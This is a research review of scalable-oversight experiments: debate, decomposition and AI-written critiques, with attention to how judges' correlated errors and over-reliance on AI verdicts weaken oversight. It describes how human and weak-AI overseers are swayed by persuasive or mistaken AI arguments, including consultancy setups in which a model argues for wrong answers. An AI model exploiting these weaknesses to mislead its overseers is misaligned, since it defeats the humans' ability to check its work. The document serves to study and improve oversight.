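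*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses nested oversight, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones over several levels, and calculates how many levels give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, that chance is below 52% when the system under oversight is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and it falls further for stronger systems. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% of the points. The calculations concern differences in ability and do not measure how often human judges disagree.

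Correlated errors can help when work must pass every part, but they can hurt when a majority vote decides. Suppose one rater judges all five parts and, depending on the day, gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. Sound work then passes 84% of the time, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. But if the same rater gives all five judgements of a single fact, the majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 97% if the errors were independent.

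### Evidence with a common weakness

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on cases where many pieces of evidence are supposed to support each other. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers would have to judge what many indirect results imply.

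Splitting this task up still leaves some matters of judgement, which might include how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new agent. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. This is why Bowkis and colleagues object to assuming that each part has one reliable judge. That assumption fairly describes debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as first proposed, although the debate paper suggested using several judges.

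Bowkis and colleagues also object to how the protocols recombine the parts. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every part is true. In a safety assessment, the answer to each part is a probability, and the answers may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent is safe but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

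Suppose each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead when it is, the chance is at least 5%. This is true even though each paper's own chance of being misleading is still 10%, and judges could have assessed each one perfectly.

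Shared training data and model weights can produce such correlations, as can biases that human reviewers have in common. Checking papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose two findings are independent, each with an even chance of being true, and a third is true exactly when the first two are both true or both false. Every pair of findings then looks independent, even though any two determine the third. An AI agent could reduce the problem by picking out a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. The stability bounds for prover-estimator debate hold for any pattern of correlation, but only because they are set for the worst case.

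Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting a question worthwhile, even if experts disagree about some parts, as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. This is broadly right, but the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose half the pieces of work are sound, the other half have a flaw in one of their five parts, and a piece is accepted only if every part passes. Judges who are right about each part 84% of the time would reach the right verdict on the whole only 67% of the time. To match someone who judges the whole directly with 84% accuracy, they would have to be right about each part 94% of the time. Judges can be much less accurate when the parts are five independent pieces of evidence about the same conclusion. If they judged each piece correctly 70% of the time, the majority would be right 84% of the time, but correlated errors would remove much of that advantage.

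Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing protocols on tasks that experts can judge easily but other people cannot. The experts' answers would provide a standard, and researchers could choose tasks whose parts are correlated in complicated ways.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought, a non-profit, tested decomposition with human participants. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was giving an honest answer about a music review. The experts could read the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one, another judge followed the same procedure to decide which expert's answer to trust.

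Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question and picked the wrong answer, so Ought started to look into giving each subtask to several people and taking a vote. Voting multiplies the work, and one game had already reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people and was still unfinished after two months. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single path through the questions, which made the game more like a debate. At that point, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer.

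Ought (2020) tried a simpler design in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

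The analysis covered 49 claims, with about four steps each and seven or eight judgements per step. The procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and rejected 24 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% when participants saw only quotations for the main claim, and 55% when they saw the claim alone. Many true claims would be expected to fail when every step must pass, but Ought also chose settings to keep false acceptances low. It chose them after seeing the data, separately for each version, and acknowledges that the results do not establish a difference between 65% and 69%.

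Ought reports that participants' estimates for the same step varied widely, but gives no agreement rate or kappa. The settings that gave 69% accuracy used almost the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the claim if any of these was below 23%. In effect, one low estimate out of about 32 could be enough to reject a claim. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Averaging would have let more false claims through, because participants tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

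Splitting up the review probably caused some of these shared errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. More judges reading the same quotations would probably make the same mistake.

Under one of the other settings, nine false claims passed. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of these cases, and that individual steps were too complex, also in eight. It suggested that the task was not clear enough and that arithmetic might be a better place to start. Evans, one of the researchers, wrote a post about the study, and Wei Dai commented that the experiments did not seem conclusive and that no further updates had followed.

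### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied decomposition to a much larger task. They divided each book into an average of about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Labellers compared summaries at different levels, judging each only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could give a high score to an accurate summary of a mistaken one.

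Even at the lowest level, a passage could be misleading on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, which the model summarised as a marriage proposal. A labeller who had read only that passage might well have accepted the summary.

Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of 40 books, which took them over 12 hours per book on average, and then rate summaries of it. The labellers agreed on which of the model's summaries were better nearly 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues report no matching figure for single passages, so this result does not show whether people agree more about parts than about wholes. The labellers had also read the entire book, which decomposition is meant to avoid.

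Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than those at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating across levels. The model's errors also made the raters less consistent, as labellers agreed with each other less often when they found the summaries they were working from less coherent. A constant accuracy of 84% is therefore probably too high for the upper levels of a tree.

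Training on all levels of the tree produced no better book summaries than training on a small part of it. Wu and colleagues list noisy comparisons at the upper levels as one possible reason, and warn against training on those levels before the lower summaries are passable. They also suggest that labellers could consult the original text when a summary is confusing. This would catch some of the errors, but labellers would save less time if they did it often, since reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as a single part of the task.

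## What debate experiments measured about their judges

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know, and report how often the judge picks the right answer. Accuracy is a sensible first measurement, but it doesn't show whether a different judge would have reached the same verdict on the same debate.

### Judges who have not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge who had not, and they could show the judge short verified quotations from it. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after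 consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The final score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who settles on 80% loses 0.32 points if right and 2.32 if wrong, so the best policy is to report one's real degree of doubt. The judges were fairly well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but they were overconfident when nearly certain.

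The causes of the mistakes give some idea of whether another judge would have made them too. In 33% of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, before the debaters could respond. A more patient judge might have got these right. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Anyone judging the same transcript would have lacked it too, so other judges are more likely to make these mistakes.

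In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had language models debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them by the quality of their explanations and how often they agreed with each other. They avoided selecting on accuracy because real overseers would not have an answer key.

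Selecting judges by how often they agree with the others works if they make independent mistakes. When the other judges are right 80% of the time, a judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of questions, and one who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%. But if most judges fall for the same kind of argument, the filter could remove the one who sees through it. In either case, the 88% agreement comes from a selected panel, and an unselected one would probably have agreed less.

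### Beliefs that judges bring with them

The stories were fictional, so the judges had almost no opinion before the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. It analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with an average of 8.8 debates per participant. Judges in both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the benefits were clearest among mainstream judges. When mainstream judges stuck to a wrong answer, their confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

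*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements about the subject they believed, then which of two specific ones. They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about the specific pair. Each person judged only one debate. In the main group of 92, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

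The improvement is real, but probably smaller than 16 points. The main group started unusually low, while the other groups started between 50% and 52%. If people's first answers were partly guesses, a group with an unlucky start would improve somewhat on a second attempt even if the debate taught them nothing. Two further groups also read a debate before discussing it, and across all three groups, accuracy among 324 people rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The main group's final score is also hard to distinguish from chance on its own, because the margin of error for 92 people is about 10 points.

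Differences between judges were larger than the effect of the debate. In the main group, 70% of judges who started with the correct general belief gave the right answer after the debate, compared with 44% of those who started with the wrong one. Some of the gap may come from the topics, since people are more likely to hold correct beliefs about easier ones. Even so, a developer who took one verdict per debate would get quite different labels depending on who judged.

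Carro and colleagues say that earlier debate experiments used a single judge per case. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. After the debate, the majority was right in 62.5% of groups. The figure was 83% for groups where most members had started with the correct general belief and 42% where most had started with the wrong one. The paper reports no agreement rate for these groups, although it could be calculated from each group's three verdicts.

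### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Debate shows the judge both sides, but Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people already know which answer the AI system prefers, as they often would in practice. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6 on average, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a replication). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This would work less well as models come to know everything their users know. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations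 and more mistakes. Reading comprehension questions showed no such pattern.

In the first new experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right on three of the four questions. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone (75%). Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. The arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but helped on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong.

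Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, or 37.5%. (In four of these, they seem to have accidentally selected the opposite of what they meant, so random error made them right.) From the overall accuracy, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Suppose these rates applied to every question and five people voted independently:

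| Model's initial answer | One person is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right (three-quarters of questions) | 82% | 96% |
| Wrong (one-quarter) | 37.5% | 28% |
| All questions | 71% | 79% |

Voting would improve the panel's average accuracy but make it less likely to catch the model's mistakes, even though catching them is the purpose of oversight. The bias is a shared error because the model's answer pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

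A second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave an initial probability, read an AI answer that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and ten people who worked with no AI help averaged 73%. After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, including in a later wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and say people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if it had little bearing on the conclusion.

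The spread of scores suggests that participants also tended to make the same mistakes. Among those without suggestions, the standard deviation was four percentage points. If they had answered 48 equally hard questions independently, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six. For scores to be this close together, two participants must typically have agreed on at least 81% of questions, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This assumes that people who did well on some questions did not tend to do worse on others. Some questions may have been hard for everyone, so the AI's answers need not explain all of this agreement. In the group with suggestions, the standard deviation was six points, so by the same calculation, agreement there could have been much lower.

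Recchia and colleagues also give a rare direct estimate of how much judges differ. In their statistical model of the probability people gave to the right answer, the standard deviation was 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions, both in log-odds. Judgments therefore depended much more on the question than on the person, whereas in the debates about unfamiliar science, a judge's starting belief made a large difference.

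### AI models as judges

Because human judges are expensive, many debate experiments use weaker AI models instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Results on the other tasks, including mathematics and logic, were mixed. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly, so these results may not carry over to people.

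*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The judges' scores gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the judge had done its own checking for 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised the critic's objection.

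Verdicts in this experiment also depended on the judge's instructions. For one successful pairing, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. The judges also had different thresholds, like the two obstetricians who differed over heart recordings. Before hearing any arguments, two of the three judges in the successful pairings accepted too many solutions and the third rejected too many. However, removing all the rebuttals from a debate left 94% to 99% of these judges' verdicts unchanged.

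The AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues were much less stable when the order of the arguments changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the right statement 83.3% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. Its verdict must therefore have changed on at least 41% of claims, although the arguments were the same. This instability isn't visible in its average accuracy of 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the judges without an artificially induced belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%.

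### What a second judge would reveal

Unlike the original debate proof, these experiments don't assume a perfectly consistent judge. Several record the judges' confidence or beliefs, and Khan and colleagues measured agreement to choose their panel. But the experiments' main results usually include inconsistency in the error rate instead of reporting it separately. The table shows what the experiments with people measured.

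| Source | Judges | Questions per judge | Accuracy | Differences between judges | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | Several | 84% | Leaderboard of average scores | Not a main result |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 of 30 recruited | Several | 88% | Agreement used for selection | Not a main result |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | About 51 in debates | 8.8 on average | Higher than consultancy | Results by prior belief | Not a main result |
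| Carro and colleagues, main group | 92 | 1 | 57.6% | Results by prior belief | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment (no debate) | 106 | 48 | 73% to 74% | Spread between participants | Not a main result; at least 81% in one group, by the calculation above |

Missing agreement rates matter because very different groups of judges can have the same accuracy. Here are three ways for judges to be right 84% of the time over 100 debates:

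| Pattern | Two judges agree | Both are wrong | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge has an independent 84% chance of being right on every debate | 73% | 3% | 93% |
| Every judge is right on 68 debates and tosses a coin on 32 | 84% | 8% | 84% |
| Every judge is right on 84 debates and wrong on the same 16 | 100% | 16% | 84% |

Extra judges help only in the first case. When researchers know the right answers, a second judge per debate is enough to measure how often both are wrong:

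$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{1 + \text{agreement rate}}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

Accuracy can also rise while agreement falls. Suppose that before any debate, all judges hold the same beliefs, so they always agree, and they are right on 60 questions out of 100. If debate then brings them to the figures in the first row of the table, accuracy rises by 24 points, but two judges now disagree on 27% of questions. The debate has replaced a large shared error with a smaller random one, which a developer who can afford several judges could reduce further by taking a vote. A developer with only one judge per debate would see the higher accuracy but would not know that a vote could raise it further.

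About 150 debates with two judges each would usually be enough to tell the first two patterns apart. The second judge would have to work from a finished transcript, because in the experiment by Michael and colleagues the judge asks questions that change what the debaters write. Testing the same judge twice would be harder, because judges in that experiment learned the right answer as soon as the debate ended, which helped them improve but ruled out a fair repeat. The quickest way to get a first figure for people may be to use the data Carro and colleagues published. Their 72 groups of three would give an agreement rate to within about eight percentage points.

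## AI-written critiques and the consistency of human evaluators

A critique gives the rater only a list of an output's alleged flaws, whereas a debate gives the judge two opposing cases. Showing several raters the same critique can affect how often they agree. It can alert all of them to an error that some would have missed, and it can pull them towards the same verdict, right or wrong. It can also add claims for them to disagree about.

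*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique that could affect raters' consistency in three ways. It was written by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find problems in code. GPT-4 had been asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". Its solution checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT found this security hole, which a hurried rater could easily miss. The critique also lists two other problems, that the function could only read files and that its error messages might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues think the critique overstates these, but some raters might take them seriously. The critique ends by demanding that all the issues be fixed, which nudges every rater towards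 a low score.

Giving raters the same facts or the same verdict makes them agree more often. But a shared verdict makes them more accurate only if it is right more often than they would have been without it, so higher agreement does not show that a critique helped anyone judge better.

### Higher agreement with lower accuracy

Suppose two raters decide whether answers are acceptable. Each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, so they agree on 68% of answers. A developer then gives both of them the same critique, which recommends the right verdict 75% of the time. On 80% of answers, chosen independently, each rater adopts the recommendation. On the rest, they judge for themselves. Each rater's accuracy is now

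$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 76\%$$

Agreement depends on how many of the two follow the critique. Both do so on 64% of answers, and then they always agree. On 32%, only one does, and they agree if the critique and the other rater are both right or both wrong, which happens 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). On the remaining 4%, both judge for themselves and agree 68% of the time, as before. Overall, they agree on

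$$0.64 \times 1 + 0.32 \times 0.65 + 0.04 \times 0.68 \approx 87.5\%$$

Agreement has risen by almost 20 points while accuracy has fallen by four. If the developer assumed independent errors and worked backwards from 87.5% agreement, the estimate of each rater's accuracy would be 93%. A critique that really did raise accuracy to 93% would produce the same agreement rate:

| | Each rater is right | Two raters agree | Both are wrong | Majority of five is right |
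|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 80% | 68% | 4% | 94% |
| Critique improves each rater's own judgement | 93% | 87.5% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Raters copy a critique that is right 75% of the time | 76% | 87.5% | 18% | 76% |

Copying harms the majority vote most. The vote corrects most individual mistakes when five raters work unaided, but when all five copy the same critique, it mostly repeats the critique's mistakes.

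Raters who copied a better critique would be right more often. If the critique were right 90% of the time, each rater would be right 88% of the time, and agreement would rise only slightly, to 90%. In this model, agreement depends mainly on how often raters follow the critique, rather than on how good it is. Raters would still miss most of the critic's errors. When the critique was wrong, each would be right only 16% of the time, compared with 80% without it.

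Critiques that make disputable claims can instead reduce agreement between raters. Suppose two raters, judging independently, would each accept a sound answer 95% of the time, and so agree 90.5% of the time. A critique then raises a false objection that independently convinces each of them 30% of the time. Each now accepts the answer 66.5% of the time, and they agree only 55% of the time. In practice, critiques may raise agreement on some answers and lower it on others.

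### Flaws in summaries

OpenAI first tested AI-written critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to list the flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, some with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to spot. The contractors worked either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with one click.

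Contractors found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. They also judged the model's own summaries more harshly, criticising 78% of them instead of 54% and giving an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

The results on planted flaws are the best evidence that the critiques gave people information they lacked, because the person who planted each flaw checked whether others had found it. The lower ratings are harder to interpret because they could reflect real flaws that unaided contractors had missed, but seeing several critiques might also make any summary look worse.

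Saunders and colleagues considered whether contractors were accepting false criticisms. They asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every criticism, and the share they considered valid was almost the same with help from AI-written critiques (71%) as without it (73%). But contractors listed many more criticisms when they had help. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

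Contractors changed the wording of only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial, they reported 1.31 flaws per answer with eight critiques and 0.74 without any, but took just over six minutes in both cases. They may have spent less time searching for flaws and used the time saved to check the critiques, but the figures would look the same if they had checked very little.

People also disagree, or waver, about whether a criticism is worth making. In one of the paper's random samples, a labeller marked the suggestion that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" (characters in a story) as helpful, but the suggestion that it "should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. The labeller may have rejected the second as a repeat, or may have been inconsistent.

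The main experiment could not show whether critiques made contractors more consistent, because no two people judged the same summary with the same help. Six people worked on each question, one for each combination of summary type and help. A few more contractors per summary would have made it possible to measure how often they agreed.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on choosing the better of two outputs, the task that produces most preference data. They took the combined view of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people brought a single rater significantly closer to that view, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. Their standard could also have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who noticed a flaw thanks to a critique would have counted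 as wrong if most of the five people had missed it.

### Bugs in code

CriticGPT came two years later. Contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed code for about 50 minutes per example, either from scratch or by editing a critique from CriticGPT. People who started from a critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews contained more invented or trivial problems than those of unaided reviewers but fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques, so they had evidently rejected some of its false claims.

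The paper also reports some of the few measurements of how consistently people judge critiques. McAleese and colleagues had pairs of contractors compare the same two critiques and checked how often they preferred the same one. Agreement was low for ordinary code that had received poor ratings during ChatGPT's training. It was much higher for code with an inserted bug when contractors could read a description of the bug. Contractors also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

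A description of a known bug is close to an ideal critique because it gives every rater the same true information. The higher agreement therefore suggests that raters disagree partly because they notice different things. However, the code also differed, and the inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural errors that contractors had caught. Raters may agree more about severe bugs because the better critique is more obvious. A cleaner test would show two groups of raters the same code and give only one group the description.

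Disagreement between raters may also worsen the critiques that are meant to help them. McAleese and colleagues trained some versions of CriticGPT only on comparisons of unmodified code, and these versions performed badly in automated tests. The team suspected that low agreement between contractors had produced a poor reward model.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

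These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found a problem, and such answers were probably worse than average. If CriticGPT found problems in a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway, then a second rater would have marked down 24% of the selected answers without seeing a critique. The effect of the critiques is probably larger than zero, but the comparison can't show how large. It also can't show how many of the reduced ratings were correct, because nobody independently checked whether the alleged problems were real.

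McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, and that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". A critic could therefore replace raters' random errors with errors they share. The most direct test would have been to train a model on labels from critique-assisted raters, but the team did not do this because it was too expensive.

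A smaller experiment measured accuracy directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. Generating a correct solution to such difficult problems had taken many attempts, and the team suspected that a critic with only one attempt could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

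### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation will always defer to the AI. Average accuracy can hide this deference. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) explained why her team would report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Help that improves accuracy overall may still make raters less accurate when the AI is wrong, which would suggest that they trust it too much.

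Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, then tested ten conditions, nine with some form of AI help and one without. Participants recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, another Gemini model had searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence score. The conditions differed in how much of this participants could see, and each had its own group of about 72 people. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so participants could not do well just by copying them.

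| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

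The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Only the combination of search results and selected evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. When participants also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also led to significant over-reliance. A verdict alone did not, but at least one form of help without significant over-reliance was close to the threshold, so the study doesn't clearly separate safe from unsafe help.

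Participants could see warnings that the AI's output might be misleading. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the pay of participants who were right at least 80% of the time, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy with or without help. Warnings and higher pay don't seem to be enough to make people check the AI's verdict properly.

Jain and colleagues focus on accuracy, but we can roughly estimate agreement between raters from their results. If raters' errors are independent given whether the AI was right, two raters would agree on about 57% of sentences without help, 62% with the evidence, and 66% with the evidence, reasoning and verdicts. By this estimate, a developer who chose the form of help with the highest agreement would show raters all three, even though this made raters less accurate than the evidence alone did and led to serious over-reliance. Actual agreement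 was probably higher with each form of help and without any, because some sentences are easier than others.

The evidence could help even when the AI's conclusion was wrong, since a quotation may be accurate even if the AI misinterpreted it. This makes over-reliance on the evidence harder to detect. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound. Poor evidence might still have misled raters in some cases.

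In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues collected about six ratings per sentence from people who saw only the search results and evidence. On the difficult sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Voting gains little when raters make the same mistakes, so this improvement is good evidence that they were still exercising their own judgement. The researchers used the majority's verdict for the difficult sentences and the AI's for the rest. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which may have slightly inflated the result.

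The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people significantly less accurate. A developer who tested critiques on new raters could therefore choose a form of help that later makes the same raters less accurate.

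The condition with two opposing outputs resembled a very short debate. Participants in this condition had the lowest accuracy, although the difference from no help could be due to chance. The condition did not cause over-reliance. It had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that participants stopped reading. Their model had not learned to argue for both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

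### Critiques of scientific papers

Scientific peer review also relies on written criticism, and its verdicts are known to be inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) cites these experiments as a reason not to judge AI reviewers by whether they match human verdicts. For that study, 45 scientists instead spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals.

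They counted a criticism as good only if it was correct, significant and well supported. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms concerned something no human reviewer had raised. AI critiques can therefore give expert readers useful facts they might otherwise miss, although all three AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human.

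The three AI reviewers came from different companies, but the overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between two people's. The comparison is not quite fair, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses, such as poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions and a tendency to exaggerate minor problems. Raters might therefore make the same mistakes even if a developer gave each of them a critique from a different model.

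In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took a rejected paper that four reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique of it without a score, and four new people who used the critique to score the paper gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four near the borderline.

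This result is striking, but it concerns one paper. Wang and colleagues chose the paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have agreed more even without a critique. The new participants were also different people from the original reviewers, whose scores came after the authors had replied to the reviews. Only two of the four new participants looked at the paper itself. The other two had little information besides the critique, so wide variation in their scores would have been surprising.

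The critique coincided with a narrower range of scores, but not with more agreement about whether to accept the paper. On this scale, a 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 is just above it. One original reviewer was below the threshold and three were above. With the critique, three were below and one was above. The majority reversed, but in both groups three of the six possible pairs were on the same side, so agreement about acceptance was 50% each time.

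It is also unclear whether the critique raised or lowered the human scores. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. The four people, who had not seen this score, all gave lower ones based on the same text. A critique without a score evidently leaves readers room to decide how much each point matters, though the choice of points may still have anchored these four.

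### Telling better judgement from copied judgement

The simplest improvement to these studies would be to give some pairs of raters the same critique of an answer and other pairs one independently written critique each. Agreement should rise in both groups if critiques make raters better judges, but only among pairs who share a critique if raters copy what they read.

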